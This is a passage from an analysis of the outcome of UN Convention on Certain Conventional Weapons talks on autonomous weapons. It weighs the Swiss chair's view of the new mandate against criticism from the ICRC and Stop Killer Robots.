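The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. They noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Their assessment has some merit, because the new mandate is to produce an instrument, whereas the previous one was to formulate elements. Including the word "negotiate" would not have removed the veto either, since Russia or the United States could still have refused to adopt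 the finished protocol.

The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and objected that it delays prohibitions on weapons that target people. Their strongest point is about the wording that was dropped, because a mandate to negotiate prohibitions and restrictions would have obliged the experts to discuss which weapons to forbid and how to limit the rest. Under the adopted mandate, a government can spend two years arguing that an instrument need only explain the existing law.

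Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the CCW. India, South Africa and South Korea had all warned in September against splitting the talks between forums, and South Africa did so while supporting a mandate to negotiate.
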